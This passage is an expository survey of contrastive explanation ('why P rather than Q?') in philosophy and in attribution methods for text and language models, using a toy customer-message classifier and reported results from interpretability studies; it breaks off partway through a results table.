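Suppose the program says "Bee" and all you know about the animal is that it has four wings. You can't give the full cause of the output, because that depends on all five features. But if someone asks why it said "Bee" rather than "Fly", you can say that the animal has four wings and a fly has two, and that settles it. (Miller admits that with a table this small you could work out the other features from the wings, but that is an accident of the example.)

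The shop's classifier shows the same thing without that accident. You can explain why Returns scored higher than Delivery without knowing whether "phone" added 2 points or 200, as long as it added the same number to both labels.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, explains that the contrastive question "why P rather than Q?" is easier because you can take for granted that either P or Q happened. In Lipton's example, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre. J. W. Carroll, one of Temple's allies, insists that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the case of a man who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. That man's preference still explains which of the two plays he picked, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason he was watching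 *Jumpers*.

Defenders of Temple's view could add a permission to assume "P or Q", but plain-fact questions don't come with one, so the reduction would reintroduce the contrast it was meant to remove. Defenders would have to admit that they find it hard to see a way around this, and none of the replies Gijsbers considers provides one.

In a variant of Temple's idea, you explain P and then observe that P ruled out Q. Lipton objects that this would make the choice of foil irrelevant, since P rules out every incompatible foil equally well. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude because he runs well in thin air. That may explain why he beat Christie, but not why he beat Williams, if Williams also runs well in thin air.

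### Does every why-question have a hidden foil?

Miller's earlier survey makes a much stronger claim, that every explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q. Hilton (1991) likewise holds that you can't understand a causal question without understanding the contrast it presupposes. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. If Miller and Hilton are right, a program that answers "Why Returns?" without a foil answers only part of the question, as does most attribution software.

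The argument for hidden foils goes roughly like this:

1. Every answer to a why-question selects some causes and leaves out others.
2. Only a contrast can justify the selection.
3. So every why-question with a good answer has a contrast, stated or not.

The first premise is mostly true. Even the unbroken causal chain that Van Bouwel and Weber ask for is a selection. Lewis describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own, and anyone who traces one chain back leaves out the others. The shop's classifier is an exception, because a person can list every score that went into the label, but explaining a language model's output requires choosing which causes to include.

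The argument fails at its second premise, although a good example supports that premise. The philosopher Germund Hesslow asked why a barn caught fire. Oxygen, dry hay and a dropped cigarette were all causes, but we cite the cigarette. According to Hesslow, we do so because we are comparing the barn with other barns that didn't burn. In his test, a cause explains the outcome if the other cases would have had the same outcome with that cause, and this case would not have had it without that cause. Oxygen fails the first condition because the other barns have it too and don't burn, whereas a lit cigarette in their hay would have burned them down.

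So a contrast can justify a selection, but it isn't necessarily the only thing that can. Lewis calls a foil only "one way" to say what information you want. Another is to specify the kind of cause, without a "rather than", as when someone asks why, "in economic terms", the United States has no significant socialist party.

Harding and colleagues give an example that is harder to reconcile with the premise. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she was just in Rome. This is a good answer if Bob didn't know about the trip, but a poor one if he did, or if he knows that it rained in Rome all week. The foil (Alice without a tan) is the same in each case, so what Bob knows must partly determine which cause Alice should cite. Harding and colleagues build a formal theory on this idea, in which a speaker chooses causes according to what the listener already knows and will want to do with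 the answer.

Gijsbers argues that defenders of hidden foils can always read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" if no better foil is available. He wants a single theory that covers all explanations. This reading is hard to refute, since every fact has a negation.

Using "not-P" as the foil keeps the conclusion but removes the reason for believing it, because "not-P" no longer picks out particular causes of P. Miller's survey reports Lipton's argument that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. In the shop's message, for example, "not Returns" means Delivery or Billing. "Broken" favours Returns over both, and "phone" favours it over Billing, so the answer is "broken" and "phone", the same as the plain-fact answer.

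Lipton tried to make such a broad foil selective. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) describes his amendment as a rule for citing the cause of P that is missing from the largest number of histories incompatible with P. For the shop's message, that cause would be "broken". But the rule can leave much of the question unanswered. Suppose a flagpole is 12 metres high because that was the height of the tallest tree at the timber merchant's. This explains why the pole isn't taller, but not why it isn't shorter.

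Lipton later argues that "not-P" is too vague to work with. To say what made the difference, you have to imagine what would have happened instead of P, and there are usually too many possibilities. A specific foil narrows them down.

I think Van Bouwel and Weber are right to recognise plain-fact questions. A person who asks "Why Returns?" may have Delivery in mind, so it makes sense to check. But if they have no particular alternative in mind, their question is still complete.

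### Within one text, between two texts, and over time

Van Bouwel and Weber sort contrastive questions by what they compare. Their three kinds carry over to text models quite neatly:

| Contrast | General question | Question about a text model |
|---|---|---|
| Within one object | Why does *a* have property P rather than Q? | Why did this text get this label rather than that one? |
| Between objects | Why does *a* have P while *b* has Q? | Why did this text get one label while that text got another? |
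| Over time | Why does *a* have P at one time but Q at another? | Why did this text get one label from the old version of the model and another from the new one? |

In the first kind of question, the foil never happened, while in the other two, which Miller calls bi-factual, both outcomes happened. For these, he follows the philosopher Petri Ylikoski in calling the second outcome a surrogate instead of a foil.

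The kind of question changes where the answer can come from. Suppose a second customer writes, "My phone came late", and the message goes to Delivery by 4 points to 2. If we ask why the first message went to Returns while this one went to Delivery, the answer is that the first contains "broken" and the second doesn't. Lipton's condition applies here as he wrote it, since the first message contains a cause and the second contains nothing corresponding to it.

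For a contrast over time, suppose the shop updates its classifier and raises the Delivery score for "late" from 2 to 4. The original message now gets 6 points for Delivery and 5 for Returns, so its label changes from Returns to Delivery. The new score explains the change. A list of the message's words can't, because they are the same before and after the update. Someone who expected an update to change a label can also ask why it didn't. If the shop had raised the score only to 2.5, the label would have stayed Returns, because Delivery would have had only 4.5 points against 5.

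Language models add a complication, because many programs that run them pick each token partly at random. The same version of a model can therefore give two different answers to the same prompt, and the random draw may be the only difference between the two runs.

Which cause explains an event depends on what the event is compared with. In Lipton's example, a drought and the government's failure to stock enough food both helped cause a famine in India. The drought may explain why India had a famine that year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with droughts did not, but the failure to stock enough food might.

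Comparisons between objects also expose a second weakness in Lewis's rule. If Smith and Jones both have syphilis but only Smith gets paresis, a disease that follows from untreated syphilis, then Smith's syphilis can't explain the difference. But it passes Lewis's test, as nearly any cause of his paresis would, because it caused Smith's paresis and could never have caused Jones's. The same happens if two messages both contain "broken" and get different labels, because the word in one message plays no part in how the classifier labels the other.

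Gijsbers and Lipton disagree about how to interpret these questions. Gijsbers thinks the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, which we answer by applying one generalisation twice. For two messages, that would mean going through the score table once for each. Lipton thinks we usually want to know about Smith alone. We would like to compare him with a version of himself who stayed healthy, but we can't observe one, so we use Jones.

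If Lipton is right, the second text should resemble the first as closely as possible. Miller's survey quotes Lipton's warning that when the histories of fact and foil have little in common, "we do not know where to begin". In interviews cited in Miller's 2021 paper, some intensive-care clinicians wanted a diagnostic system to offer close comparisons by showing them past patients with similar symptoms, though not necessarily the same diagnosis. At the time, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that answered questions comparing cases in this way.

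### Foils people expected and foils they wanted

Two people can ask the same contrastive question for different reasons. Weber and Van Bouwel distinguish foils that someone expected from foils that someone considers ideal. In 2006, 61% of Belgians aged 15 to 64 had a job. You might ask why the figure wasn't 64.4%, the European Union average, because you expected it to be, or why it wasn't 70%, because that was the Union's target. You could point to the Netherlands, where it was 74.3%, to show that the target was realistic.

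A person whose expectation failed wants to know which cause they overlooked, while a person with an ideal in mind wants to know what to change. Weber and Van Bouwel illustrate the second kind with two invented neighbouring cities, Koch City and Miasma City. Both have a cholera epidemic every ten years or so, after heavy rain. Then one year it rains heavily and only Miasma City has an outbreak. The explanation is that Koch City had built a sewage system since the last epidemic and Miasma City hadn't.

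The rain helped cause the outbreak, but it fell on both cities. The cities differ in their sewers, sewers affect the spread of cholera, and Miasma City could build some. Weber and Van Bouwel require an answer to a question about an ideal to meet all three of these conditions. They add that observing a difference between the cities is not enough to show that it mattered, so the evidence that sewers affect cholera has to come from elsewhere.

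The same cities could prompt the other kind of question. Someone who remembered the earlier epidemics would have expected cholera in Koch City too, because they hadn't taken the sewers into account. Learning about the sewers would satisfy them even if nobody could ever build another one.

Suppose two managers at the shop both ask, "Why Returns rather than Delivery?" One saw the word "late", expected Delivery and missed "broken". She only needs "broken" pointed out to her. The other has already seen "broken" but thinks that parcels damaged in transit ought to go to Delivery. He can't change what customers write, but he can change the word's score. If he lowers it from 3 to 1, Returns gets 3 points, Delivery gets 4, and the message goes to Delivery. Because both managers ask the same question, a program can't use its wording to distinguish between them.

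### Miller's definition, one condition at a time

Miller defines the difference condition formally, so that a program could check it. He uses a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the arthropod program, the variables are the five features and the output, and the table is the rule for computing the output.

A contrastive cause is a pair. The first half gives the actual values of some variables, and the second half gives other values for the same variables. For the question "Why Bee rather than Fly?", the pair has to meet five conditions:

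1. **The actual values are at least part of a cause of the fact.** Miller borrows his definition of a cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, the cause and the fact both occurred, changing the cause would have prevented the fact, and the cause contains nothing superfluous. If you change any one of the bee's features, the output stops being "Bee", so all five features qualify, including the six legs.
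2. **The foil did not happen.** The output was not "Fly".
3. **The other values are at least part of a cause of the foil in some situation the model allows.** If the animal had had all the features of a fly, then having no stinger and two wings would have been among the causes of "Fly". So would its six legs, five eyes and compound eyes.
4. **The two halves have nothing in common.** This is the difference condition. Legs, eyes and compound eyes are the same for bees and flies, so they drop out.
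5. **The set of variables is as large as possible.** No larger set meets the other four conditions.

This leaves the stinger and the wings. The fifth condition seems to require a single answer that includes both, but Miller's example lists them as separate causes in the preprint and the published version.

The mismatch comes from the first condition. A cause may contain nothing superfluous, and changing the stinger alone is enough to stop the output being "Bee". The stinger is therefore a complete cause by itself, as are the wings. Under this strict definition, the two are not parts of the same cause, and the fifth condition can't join them. Miller also allows a looser definition in which causes may contain superfluous parts, and under that one they do form one pair.

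The joint answer is more useful because both changes are needed to get "Fly". An animal like the bee but without a stinger matches no row of the table, and neither does one with a stinger and two wings, so changing either feature alone would produce "Unknown". Miller's theorem about how contrastive causes change the outcome therefore applies to the two changes together.

If the only possible change to the shop's message is deleting words, the only pair that meets the conditions is "broken" present and "broken" absent. This correctly excludes "phone". But it also excludes "late", even though deleting "broken" from a message without "late" would leave Returns and Delivery tied at 2 points each. The definition covers which differences matter, but not how much each one matters.

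Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a contrastive explanation, which also depends on what the listener knows. If the listener can already see the animal's wings, the explanation needs to mention only the stinger. This makes his theory similar to that of Harding and colleagues, since the foil rules out some causes and the listener's knowledge rules out others.

### Foils that could never happen

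Under the third condition, if no possible input leads to the foil, nothing can be a cause of it, so there is no contrastive cause. Miller thinks this is the right result, because the answer to the contrastive question should be that the foil was impossible.

In an imaginary conversation in his earlier survey, a person points out that octopuses also have eight legs and asks why the program called an image a spider rather than an octopus. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Comparing the legs or eyes of spiders and octopuses would have misled the person by suggesting that a different picture could have produced the label "octopus".

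The shop's classifier could never have chosen "Complaints", for the same reason. A label on the list can also be impossible to choose. If the shop adds a label called Other and gives it 0 points for every word, Other can tie but never win, because the remaining labels never score below 0. Someone who asks why a message went to Returns rather than Other should be told that Other could never win, and a comparison of word scores would leave that out.

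A contrastive question can wrongly assume that the fact and the foil could not both have happened. Gijsbers imagines asking why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear when Adam was planning to eat both. A good answer starts by correcting the assumption. The same applies to a classifier that can give one message several labels, where "Why Returns rather than Delivery?" may need the reply that the message could have had both labels.

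### Why two full explanations are not enough

Explaining each score and putting the explanations side by side answers "Why Returns rather than Delivery?" accurately, but leaves the reader to make the comparison. Returns got 5 points, 2 from "phone" and 3 from "broken". Delivery got 4, 2 from "phone" and 2 from "late". The reader still has to notice that "phone" cancels out and compare "broken" with "late". This is quick with four words, but could take hours with two lists of attributions for a 2,000-token document.

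Miller's survey criticises much of the AI research on contrastive questions for failing to find the differences between the two cases, even though finding them is the point of naming a foil.

More detail doesn't necessarily make an explanation more useful. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete explanation, with all the relevant laws and conditions. Many of the causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's running normally, so removing one of them might only stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

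Even a full explanation can leave out the cause that matters. A standard explanation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose assumes that the glass held, so it explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Anyone who wants the second explanation has to state that contrast, and the answer has to compare the two outcomes directly. Attribution methods can do this by explaining the difference between two scores.

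## Computing contrastive explanations for text models

We can explain why the shop's message went to Returns rather than Delivery by attributing the difference between the two scores to the words in the message. The Returns score is one point higher, and each word's contribution to that gap is what it added to Returns minus what it added to Delivery. The table gives these contributions for both possible foils.

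| Word | Returns − Delivery | Returns − Billing |
|---|---|---|
| broken | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| phone | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| late | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Total | 1 | 5 |

"Late" added nothing to the Returns score, so a plain-fact attribution gives it 0, but the contrastive attribution gives it −2 because it raised the foil's score. The numbers also measure how much each difference matters, which Miller's definition did not.

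The Billing column matches the plain-fact attributions because no word in the message scores for Billing. Naming a foil changes the explanation only if the input contains evidence for that foil.

Yin and Neubig applied this subtraction to three existing attribution methods for language models. Write s_fact and s_foil for the model's scores for the token it predicted and for the foil, and gᵢ for the gradient of s_fact − s_foil with respect to token i's embedding xᵢ. The contrastive versions are:

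- **Gradient norm:** the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in gᵢ
- **Gradient times input:** gᵢ · xᵢ
- **Erasure:** [s_fact(x) − s_fact(x without i)] − [s_foil(x) − s_foil(x without i)]

For the shop's message, gradient times input and erasure both give "broken" 3, "phone" 0 and "late" −2. The gradient norm gives 3, 0 and 2, without the minus sign, so a reader learns that "late" mattered but not that it counted against Returns.

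### Finding the contrast inside the model

A neural classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer multiplies h by a list of weights for each label to get the scores. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, subtract the foil's weights from the fact's to get a single direction:

u = w_fact − w_foil

The gap between the two scores is u · h. Anything in h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both scores, so they discard it by projecting h onto u:

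C(h) = [(u · h) / (u · u)] × u

For the shop's classifier, h can be the counts of "phone", "broken", "late" and "invoice", which are (1, 1, 1, 0). With Delivery as the foil, u is (0, 3, −2, 0), u · h is 1 and u · u is 13. The projection is (0, 3/13, −2/13, 0). The entry for "phone" is now zero, and Returns still leads Delivery by one point.

In a deep network, the numbers in h don't correspond to words. To reach the words, Jacovi and colleagues mask one and see how far the fact's share of the two labels' probability falls:

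share = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil)

Deleting "broken" lowers the share of Returns against Delivery from 0.73 to 0.12. Deleting "phone" leaves it unchanged, and deleting "late" raises it to 0.95. The share depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the projection preserves, so it is the same with or without the projection.

The same measure can also rank foils. Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. When the researchers removed information about this overlap from the model's internal representation, the share of "entailment" relative to "neutral" fell by 0.433, but its share relative to "contradiction" fell by only 0.006. Overlap was therefore a reason to prefer entailment to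 neutral but almost no reason to prefer it to contradiction, a difference that a plain-fact explanation would have missed. The procedure removes only information that a linear formula can detect, so overlap may still play a part in the choice between entailment and contradiction.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) splits the score layer by layer. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. A logit can therefore be split into one part per layer. The part from an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, can be split again into one part per position in the text.

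By the later layers, however, each position holds a mixture of several tokens. Ferrando and colleagues estimate the mixture and divide each position's contribution to a logit among the tokens in proportion. In their illustration, one position adds 10 points to a logit and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so it gets 5 + 1 = 6 points. For a contrastive explanation, they calculate each token's total for the fact and for the foil, then subtract the second from the first. These totals leave out what the model's feed-forward layers add, which Ferrando and colleagues analyse separately.

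### Writing the contrast as a sentence

Attributions can only highlight parts of the input, but some contrasts depend on knowledge that isn't in it. Suppose a person has a bag of peanuts and raisins, wants something sweeter, and eats the ____. The answer is "raisins" because raisins are sweeter than peanuts, but the text doesn't mention how either tastes.

Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, get a language model to supply the missing knowledge:

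1. Put the two possible answers into a template, such as "Peanuts are __ while raisins are __".
2. Have one language model fill the gaps, giving it the question but not the answer.
3. Add the finished sentence to the question and have a second model score both answers.
4. Repeat with other templates and pick the answer with the higher total.

With the largest gap-filling model and no task-specific training, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 60.3% on Winogrande, a set of questions like the one about raisins, and from 62.6% to 73.4% on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge about physical objects. Raters found 42.8% of the method's sentences for Winogrande helpful, compared with 22.5% for an earlier method in which a model answers its own clarifying questions. They judged only 43.0% of the new method's sentences true. The sample was also biased in the new method's favour, because it came from questions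 that the model got right with the sentences and wrong without them.

The second model receives the sentence before it chooses, so the sentence could be a cause of the choice. Paranjape and colleagues tested this by swapping the two answers in the sentence, so that "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" became "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet". Raters thought the swapped sentence supported the other answer in 66.9% of the Winogrande cases. But the model's accuracy fell only to 57.6% on Winogrande and 69.5% on PIQA, both higher than with no sentence. Much of the improvement must have come from something other than which answer the sentence favoured, so the sentences are weak evidence of why the model chose its answer.

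### Choosing a foil

The shop's manager can name Delivery as the alternative, but a program that produces explanations automatically needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to take the runner-up. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses the label with the second-highest logit, which would be Delivery here. The runner-up is the model's nearest alternative, but the person asking may have had a different one in mind.

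When a model has made a mistake, the correct output is the natural foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, found that a usable foil is often hard to get in such cases. To find the first token at which the model's answer went wrong, they had four language models each propose a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that corrected the answer when substituted for the wrong token. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than one, aTest that Returns against Delivery would narrowly fail.

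Only 17.0% of the failures on GAIA2, a set of long tasks for AI agents, met all these conditions. The figure was about 20% for both instruction-following and coding, and 40.7% for mathematics. A looser rule would keep more cases, but then the foil might be a word that wouldn't have corrected the answer.

In ordinary text, a language model can use the same evidence to rule out many possible foils. Yin and Neubig took common words as facts, paired each with 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils that had similar attributions across 500 sentences. With "he" as the fact, one group included "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". With "black" as the fact, one group consisted mostly of colours, and another of words like "Asian", "English" and "Italian". A person could therefore choose a type of word as the foil instead of a single word.

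### Why a log-probability already contains foils

Attributing a log-probability produces a contrastive explanation even if nobody has chosen a foil. The log-probability of the fact is its score minus a term that contains every label's score:

log p_fact = s_fact − log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Write ∂s for the gradient of a score with respect to some part of the input. The gradient of the last term is an average of all the scores' gradients, weighted by the labels' probabilities:

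∂ log p_fact = ∂s_fact − Σₖ pₖ ∂sₖ

The probabilities add up to 1, so ∂s_fact can go inside the sum:

∂ log p_fact = Σₖ pₖ (∂s_fact − ∂sₖ)

Each bracket is the contrast between the fact and one label, and its weight is that label's probability. The fact's contrast with itself is zero. In the shop's case, Delivery has a probability of 0.2676 and Billing has 0.0049:

| Word | Contrast with Delivery | Contrast with Billing | Attribution to log p(Returns) |
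|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 0.2676 × 3 | 0.0049 × 3 | 0.818 |
| phone | 0.2676 × 0 | 0.0049 × 2 | 0.010 |
| late | 0.2676 × (−2) | 0.0049 × 0 | −0.535 |

This is almost entirely the answer to "Why Returns rather than Delivery?", scaled down to about a quarter of its size. "Phone" has a score close to zero because it only favours Returns over a label to which the model assigns a very low probability.

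Choosing between a logit and a log-probability changes which question the explanation answers. Nguyen attributes the large difference between their rankings in OLMoE to this subtraction of the average. He also notes that Inseq and Captum, two widely used attribution toolkits, typically explain the log-probability of the next token. Their users therefore get a comparison with the other tokens the model was likely to write, even if they don't realize it.

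Wang and Wang proposed the same idea for image classifiers in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On bird photographs with two likely species, the less likely one had an average of 28.8% of the pair's probability. They then blurred each photograph except for the regions that supported the less likely species. Its share rose to 46.1% when they found those regions by attributing its logit, and to 75.9% when they attributed its probability. The gradient of the probability is the same weighted contrast multiplied by the probability. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, but these numbers closely matched the original ones.

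### A baseline is a contrast too

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline, so its explanations contrast two texts instead of two labels. With an empty message as the baseline, the Returns attributions are 3 for "broken" and 2 for "phone", which explain why the message scored 5 rather than 0. If the baseline is "My phone came late", which scores 2, then "broken" gets 3 and "phone" gets 0, because both texts contain "phone".

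The two contrasts can also be combined. With Delivery as the foil and "My phone came late" as the baseline, "late" also drops out of the explanation, and "broken" accounts for the whole change, from two points behind Delivery to one point ahead. An explanation that names its foil but not its baseline is incomplete.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) explicitly contrasts a language model's full prompt with a version in which selected tokens are masked. It scores the same stretch of the model's answer under both prompts, then divides the difference between the two scores among the masked tokens. Because the answer stays fixed, the result explains why that answer was more or less likely with the tokens than without them. It doesn't explain why the model gave that answer rather than another.

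*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) uses training texts that the model assigns to other labels as baselines. The model gives each of these reference texts a score below 0.001 for the predicted class. For each token in the text being explained, the method takes the numbers that the model computes internally and subtracts the reference text's corresponding numbers. In effect, the explanation addresses why this text got the label when the reference texts didn't, and nobody has to name a foil.

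On sentiment classification, the explanations were best with references from the other class, worst with references from the same class, and in between with random references. This makes sense because two negative reviews share much of what makes them negative, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

Han and colleagues also report that their method beat the best competing method by an average factor of 1.30 on a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because the method compares the current text with many references and keeps only the explanations that do well when it deletes their top-ranked tokens.

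### Grammar tests and a user study

Yin and Neubig tested whether naming a foil leads to better evidence, using sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They took their examples from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of almost identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The examples covered five grammatical phenomena, and for each phenomenon they wrote a rule that marks the word on which the choice depends.

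They then explained the predictions of the language models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), and checked how highly each method ranked the marked word. Overall, the contrastive versions ranked it higher than the plain ones did. For most methods, this advantage grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction. This fits the "barking" example, where plain attributions favoured the word just before the gap. The contrastive versions also beat random numbers in most cases, which the plain versions didn't always do.

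The test measures plausibility, because the marked word is the one that ought to matter and the model may have relied on another. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the BLiMP sets for this reason. In "Many people have", a model could get the plural from "many" as easily as from "people", but only "people" counts as correct under the rule. On the remaining sets, their own method ranked the marked words higher than Yin and Neubig's three methods did.

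Yin and Neubig also ran a user study of simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence, two candidate words and an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had favoured. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words and collected 4,000 judgements. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples, so participants who always picked the correct word would score 50%.

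| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Model was right | Model was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil raised students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig report both small gains as statistically significant. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, students' accuracy was close to chance even with the best explanations. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because students had to choose between the two words that these explanations compare.

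People rated 64.9% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of the plain ones, but their accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher with the contrastive explanations.

### When naming a foil changes little

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, got a much less encouraging result with text classifiers. They trained nine models, three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. Besides gradient norm and gradient times input, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

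On two-label sentiment data, the plain and contrastive attributions had a correlation above 0.99. With more labels, the match depended on the model. The table gives the range of correlations across the three sizes:

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 5 medical occupations | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 8 classes of animal | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

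The softmax derivation would probably explain the two-label result if Eberle and colleagues had attributed log-probabilities, but they attributed logits. With only one other label, the gradient of the log-probability is the contrast with that label multiplied by that label's probability, so the two kinds of attribution must be proportional. The derivation places no such constraint on logits, and two logits can share evidence, as Returns and Delivery share "phone".

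The derivation may still explain the result indirectly, through training. Training raises the log-probability of the correct label. With two labels, the same formula means that each training step raises the correct label's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The two labels' final weights therefore become near mirror images, apart from what remains of their random starting values. Every word that counts for "positive" then counts about equally against "negative", so subtracting one score from the other doubles the attributions without reordering them. Eberle and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest that LRP already takes the only alternative into account when there are two labels.

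With more labels, the training steps cancel out across all of them, so a plain logit acts roughly like an average contrast with every label. A contrast with one particular foil can give a different result. T5 generates its label as text from its whole vocabulary, so the steps don't have to cancel out among the five occupations. That would fit T5's low correlations on the biographies.

Eberle and colleagues also asked people to explain the labels of 100 biographies, with three annotators for each. Some had to highlight the words that showed why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others the words that showed why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The first group highlighted 8 words on average and the second 4. In one surgeon's biography, the first group highlighted "medical degree" but the second rightly did not, because physicians have medical degrees too.

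Agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each group. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default. That's a reasonable reading, but halving the number of words is a large effect, and the theory of contrastive explanation predicts it.

The models' contrastive attributions were no closer to the human highlights than the plain ones were, and the agreement scores differed by at most 0.06. But for each comparison, Eberle and colleagues took only as many of the model's top-ranked words as the annotators had highlighted. This would have hidden any case where a contrastive attribution was more selective than a plain one.

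### Foils that disappear in the arithmetic

A foil can also have no effect on the explanation because of the score that the method subtracts. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) covers models that translate English speech into French, Italian and Spanish text. In Italian, the "curious" in "I am curious" becomes *curiosa* or *curioso* depending on the speaker's gender, and the aim was to find which parts of the sound led the model to choose one form over the other.

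Their method masks parts of the recording and records how the probabilities of the two words change. Subtracting the foil's change from the fact's change, as in contrastive erasure, barely worked. For English to French, the resulting maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the plain ones. An invented example shows why. The model gives the fact a probability of 0.6 and the foil 0.001, and we mask two parts of the sound separately:

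| Masked part | Fact | Foil | Difference score | Fall in the fact's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 → 0.3 | 0.001 → 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.001 → 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Masking A makes both words half as likely, so A has nothing to do with gender. Masking B makes the foil 50 times as likely, but the difference score still ranks A first because the foil's probability is too small to affect the subtraction. Conti and colleagues replaced the difference with the share that Jacovi and colleagues had used, and the correlation with the plain maps fell to 0.33.

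Subtracting logits would also have avoided the problem. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so A would score 0 and B about 4.1. Conti and colleagues write that Eberle's group had noted the same limitation, but that group subtracted logits, so their near-identical attributions must have had another cause.

To check the new maps, Conti and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked parts of the sound and ran the model again. When they ranked the parts by the difference score, deleting 2% of the input left fewer than 20% of the outputs containing either form of the word, so the deletions had destroyed the word itself. When they ranked them by the share, more than 30% of the outputs still contained either form after a 20% deletion. Of the feminine words that still appeared in either form after a 5% deletion, over 70% switched to masculine.

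In the other direction, only about 30% ever switched. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine by default. If so, no part of the sound made the model choose the masculine. The correct explanation is that nothing in the sound led it to choose the feminine, and a map of the sound cannot show that.

### Explaining language models' mistakes

Tan and colleagues used a version of LRP to explain the gap between a wrong token and the right one in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In one case, the task was to write a travel plan in Shakespearean style with no commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted strongly against the comma. The attributions clearly showed this effect in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one.

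Across all four types of task, the models most commonly gave too little weight to a relevant word. For instruction-following, agent tasks and coding, the attributions alone revealed a cause in most of the cases that had a usable foil. On average, masking about two of the top-ranked tokens was enough to turn the model away from its error.

Mathematical failures were harder to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the attributions through the model's layers. One model, given "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" to continue, wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. This mistake comes from the calculation and can't be attributed to any word in the prompt.

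Two of the researchers judged by eye whether an attribution map revealed the cause of a failure. People who know the right answer can easily see a reason in a map, so these judgements are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The masking result is stronger evidence because it came from running the model again.

### Testing attributions with rewritten inputs

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid the unnatural text that masking produces by having a second language model rewrite the important words, a design similar to MiCE, an earlier program for finding edits that change a label. The test runs as follows:

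1. Compute contrastive attributions for the predicted label against the runner-up.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions.
3. Have the second model, the editor, fill the gaps with text that fits the runner-up.
4. If the label doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

A method passes with a low score if it finds the few tokens that the label depends on. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, in a version that they had trained for each task and in a general instruction-following version. They used 200 texts per dataset. These are the average percentages of tokens masked with one of their three editors:

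| Attribution | Task-trained, film reviews (2 labels) | Task-trained, news (4 labels) | General, film reviews | General, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
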